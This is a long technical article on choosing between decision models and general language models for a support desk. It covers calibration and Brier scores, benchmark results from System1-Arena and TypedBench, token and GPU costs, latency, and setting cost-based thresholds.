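Switching between open models can be easy. According to k33g, the programs llama.cpp and Ollama, which run models on a user's own computer, offer the same interface for all decision models. But the same field in a reply can mean different things. In k33g's example, a wizard in a role-playing game is about to be hit by an ogre, and d1-3B has to choose one of five spells. It gives "shield" a probability of 0.878 and reports a confidence of 0.848. These numbers fit the formula

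confidence = (*p*_max − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

where *p*_max is the highest probability and *K* is the number of options. The confidence is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. A highest probability of 0.75 would give a confidence of 0.50 with two options and 0.72 with ten, although the chance of being right should be 75% in both cases if the model is well calibrated.

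Laya calculates its confidence differently, and Li found that this confidence differed from the highest probability by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.01 for Jev. If the desk sent every ticket with a confidence below 0.9 to a person, switching from Jev to Laya could greatly change how many tickets its staff have to read, even if both models gave the same probabilities. Applying the threshold to the highest probability instead avoids this problem.

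## How accurate each approach is on the same questions

Makers of decision models usually report results on questions they chose themselves, so a developer can't compare two models by their published scores. System1-Arena, from October 2026, gives the same questions to decision models and general models. It contains 92,125 questions from 268 public sources, which Chen and colleagues grouped into 105 tasks, such as detecting phishing or judging whether a patch fixes a bug. It also has 138 closed-loop environments, in which each decision a model makes changes the situation it faces next.

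Chen and colleagues tested 30 models: 7 closed general models, 13 open general models and 10 decision models, including OpenAI's Decisions API. The decision models returned probabilities directly. The closed general models wrote a number for each option in JSON, and the open models' probabilities came from answer reading. The researchers turned reasoning off where possible. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and the two gpt-oss models always reason, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

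The main results cover the 78,362 questions, in 87 tasks, that don't involve agents. Each task has the same weight in the overall score.

### The Brier score with several options

For each question, Chen and colleagues calculate

Brier score = Σ_o (*p*(*o*) − *t*(*o*))²

where *p*(*o*) is the model's probability for option *o*, and *t*(*o*) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. On a yes-or-no question it is twice the squared error used earlier, because it counts both "yes" and "no".

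On the ticket about the bounced payout, answer reading gave probabilities of 0.77 for billing, 0.09 for technical, 0.14 for account and 0.01 for sales. The score is 0.08 if billing is correct and 1.34 if account is. Equal probabilities for all four teams would score 0.75 whichever team is correct.

For some questions, *t* is the share of human annotators who chose each option. If 60 of 100 annotators found a comment hateful, a model scores best by giving "hateful" a probability of 0.6.

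### Overall results

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed general, with reasoning | 81.1 | 0.232 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed general | 77.4 | 0.340 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Open general, answer reading | 73.9 | 0.474 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0 | 0.343 |
| Jev 1.13 | Decision model | 72.6 | 0.349 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed general | 71.2 | 0.461 |
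| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Decision model | 70.9 | 0.369 |
| Decisions API | GPT-6 Luna without text | 68.6 | 0.424 |
| Laya | Small decision model | 44.5 | 0.660 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was about eight points more accurate than the best decision model but cost far more. Reasoning explains only part of its lead, since GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off still beat every decision model by more than four points.

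The models from Gemma to Microsoft-Decision-1 are within three points of each other, and a different selection of tasks could easily change their order. But the order of the three best-known decision services has some independent support. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) reports their scores on the Decision Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as 57 for Jev, 54 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 48 for the Decisions API. Liquid's d1 Ultra scored 65.

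Many of the tasks are much harder than choosing among five teams, and some have labels that people disagree about, so an accuracy of 73% doesn't mean that the support desk would misroute 27% of its tickets.

### The same model before and after specialisation

Vega and Jev differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show whether specialising a general model helps. Five pairs of models in System1-Arena provide a more direct test, because both models in each pair come from the same underlying model or a close relative. The table shows the change from the general model to the specialised one, with accuracy and success in percentage points. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

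| Specialised model | General model | Accuracy | Brier score | Single agent steps | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | +2.9 | −0.048 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Qwen3.5-9B | +5.6 | −0.091 | −2.7 | +6.8 |
| Decision-2.0-Kai-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B | +11.0 | −0.400 | −9.6 | +0.4 |
| CLM-8B | Qwen3-8B | −17.8 | +0.034 | −19.3 | −0.8 |
| Decisions API | GPT-6 Luna | −2.6 | −0.037 | −2.0 | −6.1 |

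Post-training helped the smallest model most, perhaps because Qwen3-0.6B was only 39.2% accurate on these questions beforehand. Vega's base model could already answer most of the questions that Vega got right.

CLM's large loss probably comes from its design. It compresses the text into one embedding without seeing the options, and in this test it received only the last 2,048 tokens of each text. The result is therefore evidence against this design for general-purpose decision models, but not against post-training.

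The Decisions API gave better probabilities but lower accuracy. If the service is GPT-6 Luna behind a different interface, as Chen and colleagues describe it, Luna's internal probabilities are better than the ones it writes out. But the drop in accuracy is then surprising, because the same model is answering the same questions.

### Why the Decisions API scored lower

Most of the loss comes from one type of question:

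| Domain | GPT-6 Luna | Decisions API | Jev | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 72.4 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 79.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 75.3 | 74.5 | 81.9 | 91.6 |
| Subjective judgments | 69.0 | 38.3 | 69.7 | 79.6 |
| Professional fields | 71.3 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 79.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.2 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Structured data | 77.3 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 95.2 |
| Code | 66.4 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 82.0 |
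| Forecasting | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.1 | 61.6 |
| Dialogue | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.5 |
| Filtering, grouping and ranking | 73.1 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Judging model outputs | 67.1 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 77.8 |
| Safety | 86.5 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| Routing | 62.2 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 72.3 |

The Decisions API was 30.7 points less accurate than Luna on subjective judgments. This domain has only 4 of the 87 tasks, but it accounts for more than half of the overall gap. Without it, the gap would be about 1.2 points.

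The Decisions API's largest loss is on subjective judgments, probably because it refuses some inputs. Chen and colleagues give no credit for a refused question, and they note in their appendix that if the API refuses a request once, it refuses it every time. They don't link refusals to the score on subjective judgments, but that domain includes hateful comments and conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The second-largest loss is in safety, where offensive text is also common.

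Refusals worsen the Brier score less, because an unanswered question counts as giving every option equal probability. On a yes-or-no question that scores 0.5, while a confident mistake can score almost 2.

If refusals are the cause, the Decisions API loses very little accuracy on ordinary text by not writing its answer. The support desk would still have to plan for refusals, since angry customers sometimes send abuse or threats. A person may need to see these tickets, so the desk's software should send any refused ticket to a member of staff.

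### What post-training adds

Gemma-4-31B was more accurate than all ten decision models, even though it had no special training for decisions. A developer who wants only the top answer may therefore gain more from a better general model than from a specialised one.

Gemma's probabilities were much worse than Vega's, however, with a Brier score of 0.474 against 0.343 (lower is better). If Gemma had been certain of every answer, its 73.9% accuracy would have given it a score of 2 × 0.261 = 0.522. Its actual score is only slightly better, so its probabilities add little information to its top answers. Vega would have scored 0.540 if it had always been certain, much worse than its actual score.

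In this comparison, post-training mainly improves the model's probabilities. Part of that improvement is possible without that post-training. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a comparison using seven political science studies, cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points when OpenAI post-trained it for chat. Earlier research found that adjusting the temperature largely reverses this kind of increase.

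In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared Gemma-4-31B with Jev on OpenDecisions, a set of 2,352 questions they wrote. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy, adjusted for guessing, and a measure of its calibration. With answer reading and temperature scaling, untrained Gemma scored 79.6 and Jev scored 80.1. Training Gemma with LoRA on 261,561 decisions raised its score to 89.0. Training only a new output layer brought little or no benefit, so the gain came from changes inside the model.

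The improvement may be smaller on other questions. The same programs generated 28,442 of the training questions and some of the test questions, using different random values. Qwen3.8-27B also helped label both sets. On public datasets, the trained models were only about as accurate and well calibrated as Jev.

Their software also changes any yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is closer. For example, a 0.55 probability that a ticket is a refund request becomes 0.801. A desk that wants to find its doubtful tickets should turn this step off.

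### Questions that need more than a quick answer

Claude Opus 5.5 had very little advantage over Jev in retrieval, dialogue and filtering, and none in safety. Its lead was 16 to 18 points in structured data, code and forecasting. These tasks often require a model to combine several facts, such as the rows of a table or the steps of a program. Vega did better than Jev on structured data and code, but trailed Opus by about 12 and 13 points.

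Forecasting was the hardest domain for most models. One task is to pick which of three energy commodities will rise most in price over 90 days. The Decisions API was the best decision model, at 48.3%, compared with 61.6% for Opus. Some of that difference could come from memory, because one source is a collection of forecasting questions published in 2024, and a newer model's training data may have included the outcomes.

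On questions that depend on knowledge, the size of the underlying model probably matters more than the output format. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 14.5 points below Qwen3.8-27B with a low level of reasoning. Jev scored 8.7 points above Microsoft-Decision-1 and matched the Decisions API.

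Reasoning can close some of these gaps. When Chen and colleagues let four open models reason with a limit of 2,048 tokens, three became more accurate than Jev. However, reasoning made Qwen3.8-27B overconfident.

DiffusionGemma's large drop in accuracy with a 128-token reasoning limit may come mostly from the prompt. Accuracy fell by about as much, 13.5 points, when the model received the reasoning prompt but no reasoning. The prompt probably makes the model more likely to continue reasoning than to answer. Developers who want fast answers are better off turning reasoning off completely than setting a low limit.

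### From single steps to whole tasks

An agent can make good individual decisions and still fail its task. Chen and colleagues measured both decision quality and task success. To test individual decisions, they gave models recorded situations and asked questions such as which action to take next. To test whole tasks, they used closed loops in which software described each situation in text, listed the possible actions, carried out the model's choice and showed the model the result.

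| Model | Accuracy on single steps (%) | Step questions without an answer (%) | Closed-loop success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3 | 0.3 | 32.9 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8 | 13.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.9 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 67.8 | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| Decisions API | 67.2 | 0.1 | 16.9 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 65.2 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8 | 0.0 | 5.7 |

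Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B have the same accuracy on single steps but very different task success rates. They may differ in how well they recover from a mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate. If a task needed five correct decisions in a row, a model with 67.8% accuracy would succeed 14% of the time. This applies equally to all three models, so it can't explain the differences between them.

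Another possible explanation is that Vega and Jev left about 13% of the step questions unanswered, and these count as errors. This was perhaps because some of the recorded histories were too long for them. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was probably closer to 78%. In the closed loops, they answered almost everything.

This also weakens the finding that all five specialised models lost accuracy on single steps. Vega and Microsoft-Decision-1 might have beaten their general counterparts if they had answered every question. The Decisions API's two-point loss is the clearest case of lost accuracy, because almost none of its answers were missing.

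Jev's success rate of 17.4% is an average that counts each environment equally, and 40 of the environments are versions of one puzzle game, *Baba Is AI*, which Jev rarely solved. The average therefore doesn't mean that Jev would fail at most office tasks. Jev completed 91% of 114 telecom support tasks, but only 29% of 100 online shopping tasks.

Results also depend on who supplies the options, because a decision model can only choose from those it is given. In one coding test, Jev fixed 40% of the bugs when software gave it several patches that included a correct one, and 12% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the possible actions instead.

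The way a website presents its options can also affect what a model chooses. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) had agents buy groceries in a simulated shop, choosing between two products in each of six categories. With no product preselected, Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and d1 chose the target product about half the time. When the shop preselected it, they kept it in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases. The agents had little reason to prefer the other product, so keeping the default isn't necessarily a mistake, but a shop could use preselection to sell more expensive goods. General models may have much the same weakness, since they kept the default in about 90% of cases in an earlier version of the experiment.

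### Applying a written rule

The support desk's own questions depend on its policies, which public datasets don't contain. *TypedBench* tests the ability to apply such policies, using generated cases whose correct answers follow from a written rule. One rule assigns each ticket a priority from 0 to 4. The priority starts at 0 for a simple question, 1 for a request and 2 if the customer can't use the product or money is at stake. The rule then adds 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if they have a gold or enterprise account.

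The researchers tested each model on 500 tickets and expressed the same rule in several ways:

| Model | Median accuracy (%) | Range across wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on similar tickets | 100 | 100 |
| Jev 1.13 | 87.4 | 70.8–94.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, answer reading | 67.0 | 64.0–71.0 |
| Kev-9B | 56.5 | 47.6–66.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, answer reading | 52.1 | 33.2–58.4 |
| Laya, English version | 34.3 | 22.0–37.2 |
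| Always the most common priority | 33.8 | – |

Here Jev was about 20 points more accurate than Gemma, which had been slightly ahead in System1-Arena. Perhaps TypeSafe trained Jev on many rules of this kind. Jev's advantage was specific to this question. Jev correctly detected 98.4% of phishing emails, compared with 96.9% for Gemma and 99.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. Kev-9B, an open decision model built on the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, detected only 73.9%, so post-training for decisions doesn't always help.

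Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points between wordings that meant the same thing. Asking "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" instead of asking whether the message was phishing lowered accuracy by 23 points. A desk should therefore test several wordings of each question before choosing one.

Jev still found the right passage when the number of options rose to 255, while Laya's accuracy fell almost to zero before the list reached 100. Giving Laya more tokens for its option descriptions made no difference in this test, so the cuts that Li found in Laya's code can't fully explain the drop.

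Jev had more trouble when information was missing. When the researchers removed the type of account from a ticket, two priorities were equally plausible, but Jev still gave one of them a probability of 0.89 on average. When they removed the correct team from the options and added "none of the above", Jev chose that option only 56% of the time, compared with 98% for Kev-9B.

### When good probabilities lead to bad decisions

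Jev was underconfident on ticket priority and phishing, meaning its answers were right more often than its probabilities implied. Gemma was strongly overconfident on the same questions. Temperature scaling would need a *T* of 0.66 to correct Jev's probabilities on ticket priority and 5.13 to correct Gemma's.

Underconfidence can lead to bad decisions when software uses the probabilities to weigh one kind of error against another. Suppose missing a phishing email is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of phishing, the software should flag an email when *p* is above 4.8%, the point where 20*p* equals 1 − *p*. Jev's top answers were almost always right, but it gave nearly all legitimate emails a phishing probability above 4.8%, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails.

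*TypedBench* found a similar problem with ticket priority, where the penalty per level was twice as large for setting a priority too low as for setting it too high. Following Jev's top answer gave a total penalty of 1,080 units per 10,000 decisions. Using Jev's probabilities to choose the priority with the lowest expected penalty raised the total to 2,300. With Kev-4B, a smaller and less accurate model, using the probabilities lowered the total from 8,980 to 5,000.

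These results show that Jev's good Brier score in System1-Arena, an average across many tasks, doesn't guarantee that its probabilities suit one particular decision. Jev's probabilities ranked its own answers well, so the desk could still use them to decide which tickets to check first. Before using them to calculate costs, the desk should correct them with its own labelled tickets.

### Noisy labels and familiar questions

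System1-Arena takes its labels from the original datasets, including any mistakes, so a model loses points when its answer is right but the label is wrong. Label noise can also hide differences between models. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* includes a set of workflow questions that another model labelled. When that model answered the questions again, it agreed with the reference labels only 73.5% of the time. Jev agreed with them 72.7% of the time, which may reflect the quality of the labels more than Jev's accuracy.

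Many of the datasets are also several years old, so models may have seen the test answers in training. Training on a dataset's training portion is legitimate, but it can still make a comparison uneven. The open decision model decider-2b, for example, was trained this way on CLINC-150, a collection of customer requests included in System1-Arena. If Vega or Microsoft-Decision-1 had similar training, some of their gains over their base models would come from familiarity with the datasets and might not carry over to the support desk's tickets. *TypedBench* avoids this problem by generating new cases, but its tickets follow templates and are more regular than real ones.

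That regularity also helps explain DistilBERT's perfect score. It had trained on 5,977 tickets from the same generator, after the researchers removed any that matched the test set. Real tickets would be harder, but Valdes Gonzalez found that small trained encoders could beat prompted general models on real text too.

System1-Arena's 30 models include no classifiers trained for the task, so it can't show whether a desk with thousands of labelled tickets should use a decision model or train its own classifier. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* reviewed 17 earlier evaluations, and none fully compared several hosted and open decision models while also testing a classifier trained for the same task. For now, the desk would have to run that comparison on its own tickets.

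## What a million decisions cost and how long each takes

Vendors of hosted models charge for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes. For one request:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Prices are per million tokens. A support desk with a million tickets a month can therefore read them directly, because one more token on every ticket adds exactly the listed price to its monthly bill. In early December 2026, the prices in dollars per million tokens were:

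| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.042 | – | Free |
| Decisions API | 0.10 | 0.01 | Free |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | – | 3.75 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |

Optimizely's *LLM models list*, a catalogue of AI prices, rounds Jev's price to $0.04. The prices of the GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and Luna's price comes from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). Some of these prices are temporary. Google Cloud will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, and Willison reported that Google had scheduled the same increase for Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December, which the table includes.

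With 800 tokens of text and 60 for each of the four questions, a ticket takes 1,040 input tokens. The desk's monthly bill would be:

| Method | Output tokens per ticket | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0 | $44 |
| Decisions API | 0 | $104 |
| GPT-6 Luna, JSON reply | 25 | $117 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning and JSON | 325 | $267 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, JSON reply | 25 | $2,330 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, reasoning and JSON | 325 | $5,330 |

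Every text model in the price table costs five times as much per output token as per input token. For a ticket of this size, output makes up most of the bill only when it exceeds 208 tokens. Reasoning easily exceeds that length, but a short JSON reply doesn't.

Sending the four questions separately would more than triple the Decisions API bill, to $344, because the service would process each ticket four times. If the last three requests can use a cached copy of the ticket, the bill falls to $128. Caching would also cut the monthly cost of adding a 1,200-token policy to the instructions from $120 to $12. Storing the text can cost extra. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to keep tokens for 30 minutes, and 2.5 times to keep them for 12 hours. This would add little to the desk's bill, because the roughly 690 tickets that arrive every half hour would share the stored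 policy.

OpenAI takes 30% off Luna's prices for background requests if it is allowed up to two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it is allowed up to eight. For a desk that can wait that long, the JSON reply would cost $82 or $70 a month, less than the Decisions API at its normal price.

### Cost and speed on the same requests

Chen and colleagues recorded what they paid for each hosted model in System1-Arena and how long a typical request took. The costs below are for a million requests at the prices on the test days. One request can contain several questions.

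| Model | Cost per million requests | Median latency (ms) | Output tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | $38 | 304 | 0 |
| Jev 1.13 | $52 | 321 | 0 |
| Decisions API | $111 | 140 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $143 | 1,276 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2,833 | 1,446 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10,380 | 2,293 | 132 |

Moving from GPT-6 Luna to the Decisions API cut median latency about ninefold but cost by only 22%. Luna's 40 output tokens per request account for $20 of its $143 per million decisions. The other $123 pays for about 1,230 input tokens per request, which the model must process whether or not it writes a reply. The Decisions API's $111 corresponds to about 1,110 input tokens per request. Its input may be shorter because the prompt doesn't have to explain the JSON format.

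The effect on latency is much larger, partly because Luna writes its 40 tokens one at a time. At the 10 ms per token assumed for the support desk, that would account for only 400 of the extra 1,136 ms.

Ramp, an OpenAI customer, reported a fourfold speedup but only a 30% saving over Luna, which fits this pattern. Sierra, another customer, reported saving 90% per call. Removing a short Luna reply can't save that much, so Sierra's previous approach probably used a more expensive model or much more text.

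Jev costs less than the Decisions API because it charges less per token. At $0.042 per million tokens, its $52 bill for a million decisions covers about 1,240 tokens per request, slightly more than OpenAI counted. To lower the bill from either service, a developer has to send less text, for example by removing email signatures and old replies that don't affect the answer.

### When a cheaper system pays for itself

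Suppose a company spends *B* dollars on building or switching to a cheaper system. If the cost per request falls from *c*_before to *c*_after, it recovers the money after

*N* = *B* / (*c*_before − *c*_after)

requests. Take a $20,000 project that produces a system as cheap to run as Microsoft-Decision-1, at $38 per million requests. Using System1-Arena's costs:

| Previous system | Saving per million requests | Requests to recover $20,000 | Time at one million a month |
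|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10,342 | 1.9 million | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2,795 | 7.2 million | 7 months |
| GPT-6 Luna | $105 | 190 million | 16 years |
| Decisions API | $73 | 274 million | 23 years |
| Jev | $14 | 1.4 billion | 119 years |

A company that uses an expensive reasoning model for simple decisions can therefore recover the cost quickly, while one that already uses a cheap hosted service needs hundreds of millions of requests to do so.

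The longer payback periods also assume that prices stay the same, which is unlikely. In System1-Arena, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $301 per million requests and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost $143. The project would have needed 76 million requests to pay for itself against the older model, but 190 million against the newer one. A company halfway through such a project when the new model came out could have got most of the expected saving by switching to it.

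The formula also leaves out errors. Opus was 10.2 percentage points more accurate than Microsoft-Decision-1. If each request contained one question, switching from Opus to Microsoft-Decision-1 would save $10,342 per million requests and cause about 102,000 more wrong answers. That saves about 10 cents per additional error, which pays for 12 seconds of staff time at $30 an hour. A company that needs even a minute to correct a mistake would be better off paying for Opus, unless the cheaper model is nearly as accurate on the company's task. The company could also use Opus only for cases where a cheaper model's answer is uncertain.

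The difference in price among the cheap services hardly matters. Jev costs $14 more per million requests than Microsoft-Decision-1 and was 1.7 points more accurate, which would mean about 17,000 fewer errors. A similar gain in accuracy on the desk's own tickets would be worth many times the extra $14.

### Running an open model on a rented GPU

With a self-hosted model, the desk pays for time on a GPU instead of tokens:

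cost per request = GPU-seconds per request × hourly price / (3,600 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of rented time that the GPU spends answering requests. At 10%, each request costs ten times as much as at 100%, because nine tenths of the rent pays for idle time.

The price of renting a GPU changes from week to week. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives a list price of $2.73 at Massed Compute, a GPU rental company. Another index had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28 on 7 September, as 정 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In late November, H100 rents rose over one week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental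 Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia chips.

Chen and colleagues measured GPU time in H100-equivalent seconds. At $2.74 an hour, a million requests would cost:

| Model | GPU-seconds per 1,000 requests | Full utilisation | 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 12 | $9 | $91 |
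| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 25 | $19 | $190 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 | $27 | $274 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 316 | $241 | $2,405 |

Vega costs more than twice as much as the Decisions API even if the GPU is always busy. Its base model, Qwen3.8-27B, needed only 142 GPU-seconds per 1,000 requests, so better software might make Vega much cheaper. Gemma-4-26B-A4B is cheap to run for its size because it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. It was more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B in System1-Arena (69.9% against 65.3%) and needed less GPU time, but its probabilities were worse.

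Self-hosting costs the same as a hosted service when utilisation equals the self-hosted cost at full utilisation divided by the hosted price. For Qwen3.5-9B, this break-even utilisation is 27 / 52, or about 53%, against Jev and 72% against Microsoft-Decision-1. Below those levels, the hosted service is cheaper. At the advertised rate of $3.53 an hour, the break-even utilisation against Microsoft-Decision-1 rises to 93%. Laya breaks even with Jev at only 18%, but it was 28 points less accurate.

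High utilisation is hard to combine with fast answers because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and the GPU handles them one at a time, the average wait in the queue is

wait = *S* × *U* / (2 × (1 − *U*))

where *S* is the time per request and *U* is the utilisation. If Qwen3.5-9B needs 36 ms per request, the average wait is 18 ms at 50% utilisation, 162 ms at 90% and 342 ms at 95%. Batching shortens the queue, but a company still needs spare capacity for its busiest hours. A vendor has customers in different time zones and industries, whose busy periods partly cancel out.

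The support desk would fall far short of these levels. Renting an H100 for a month costs about $2,000, and it could answer 73 million requests in that time with Qwen3.5-9B. If one of the desk's tickets takes about as much work as a System1-Arena request, its million tickets would need 10 hours of GPU time, a utilisation of 1.4%. The desk would pay $2,000 for work that costs $44 with Jev. It would need about 38 million tickets a month to match Jev's price in System1-Arena. It could rent the GPU for only 20 minutes a day, but most tickets would then wait for hours.

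The same problem affects models that write text. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that self-hosting open models costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilisation. That is less than Luna's $0.50, but at 10% utilisation the cost would be $1.20 to $3.50.

A small encoder avoids most of this expense because it doesn't need a GPU. The two-processor server that Valdes Gonzalez used would cost about $139 a month. One server could probably keep up, since a ticket arrives only every 2.6 seconds.

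### Staff time at the support desk

For this desk, staff time costs more than running any of the cheap models. Suppose support staff cost $30 an hour, developers cost $100 an hour, and answering the four questions by hand takes two minutes per ticket. Each labelled ticket then costs $1. Every option needs 500 labelled tickets for testing and another 200 each month for checks, which comes to $2,900 in the first year.

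A hosted service might take a developer 20 hours to set up and two hours a month to maintain. Running an open model without training it might take 40 hours, then eight hours a month for updates and failures. For a trained encoder, assume a $20,000 build, made up of 5,000 labelled tickets and 150 hours of development, and the same eight hours a month. These are illustrative figures, but they give a sense of the proportions:

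| Option | Model or server, first year | Staff time, first year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $500 | $7,300 | $7,800 |
| Decisions API | $1,200 | $7,300 | $8,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, JSON reply | $1,400 | $7,300 | $8,700 |
| Trained encoder on a small server | $1,700 | $32,500 | $34,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, JSON reply | $28,000 | $7,300 | $35,300 |
| Qwen3.5-9B on a rented H100 | $24,000 | $16,500 | $40,500 |

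The first three options are within $900 of each other, so the desk should choose among them by accuracy, speed and the quality of their probabilities. The desk can't recover the cost of building the encoder through a lower bill, because the encoder's additional maintenance costs $600 a month, nearly 14 times the desk's entire bill for Jev.

The encoder could still be the best choice if it makes fewer mistakes. If a wrong answer takes a minute of staff time to correct, it costs 50 cents. At a million tickets a month, an encoder that correctly routed two more tickets in every hundred would prevent 20,000 mistakes and save $10,000 a month, so it would pay for itself in about two months. A desk that receives 10,000 tickets a month would save only $100 a month, less than the cost of maintaining the model.

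Changes to the labels can also alter the result. If the desk reorganises its teams twice a year and has to relabel 1,000 tickets each time, the encoder costs another $2,000 a year, not including retraining.

### Slow requests, distance and cold starts

A median doesn't measure how slow the slower half of requests are. If the median is 140 ms, half take longer, and a few may take several seconds because of a long input, a queue or a failed connection. Developers therefore also look at the 95th or 99th percentile, known as the tail. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, Sierra reports a 95th percentile of under 280 ms for its use of the Decisions API. The 280 ms limit is twice the median in System1-Arena, though the requests were different.

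Slow requests matter more when one task requires many decisions. Suppose an agent makes 20 in a row. At the median speeds in System1-Arena, they would take about 26 seconds with GPT-6 Luna and 3 seconds with the Decisions API. But if 5% of requests are slow and the delays are independent, about 64% of these tasks would include at least one slow request (1 − 0.95²⁰).

One remedy is to send a second copy of any request that hasn't finished within the 95th-percentile response time and use whichever answer arrives first. This adds about 5% to the number of requests. It helps when a request is slow because the server is busy, but not when the ticket is unusually long. The desk's software also needs a time limit, after which it can put the ticket in a general queue for a person to sort.

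Distance sets a minimum delay that a faster model can't reduce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip to a server 10,000 km away takes at least 100 ms. Cables don't run in straight lines, which adds to the delay. Opening a new secure connection usually takes two more round trips before the request can start, or another 200 ms at that distance, so software that makes frequent decisions should keep its connection open.

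For users far from the server, location can matter as much as the model. OpenAI has added capacity for the Decisions API in several parts of Asia and offers processing in the US and the EU. Requiring processing in a particular region adds 10% to the price of its recent models.

System1-Arena's latencies for hosted services include network time, and those for Jev also include time in a gateway, a service that forwards requests, so the Decisions API's lead over Jev might differ for a user elsewhere. Models on the researchers' own hardware were often faster, at 77 ms for Qwen3.5-9B and 60 ms for Gemma-4-31B. But low latency doesn't mean low cost. Llama-3.3-70B answered in 46 ms while using 241 ms of H100-equivalent time per request, so it must have run on several GPUs at once or on ones faster than an H100.

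A cold start happens when a request arrives and no server has the model ready. The host first has to start a machine and load the model's weights into GPU memory. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.5-9B takes up 18 GB and Vega 54 GB. If the machine reads 2 GB a second, loading takes 9 seconds for Qwen and 27 for Vega, plus the time to start the software. Laya takes less than a second to load.

Some hosting companies charge only while a model is running and shut it down when no requests arrive. The customer doesn't pay for idle time, but the first request after each quiet period has to wait for a cold start. This arrangement suits a team that sorts a batch of documents every evening. It wouldn't help the support desk much, because tickets arrive every few seconds and the model would rarely shut down. An application that gets a few requests an hour and needs each answer within 200 ms has to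 pay for an idle server or use a shared service that other customers' requests keep running.

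## Setting thresholds and placing a fast model in front of a larger one

A decision model returns a probability, and the desk's software has to choose an action based on it. Suppose a ticket has a 0.30 probability of needing a person before anything else happens. The software can hold the ticket for review or let it through, and the better choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

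### A threshold from the costs of two errors

Holding a ticket that didn't need a person is a false positive, with cost C_fp. Letting through one that did is a false negative, with cost C_fn. If *p* is the probability that the ticket needs a person, holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Holding is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_fn

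which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

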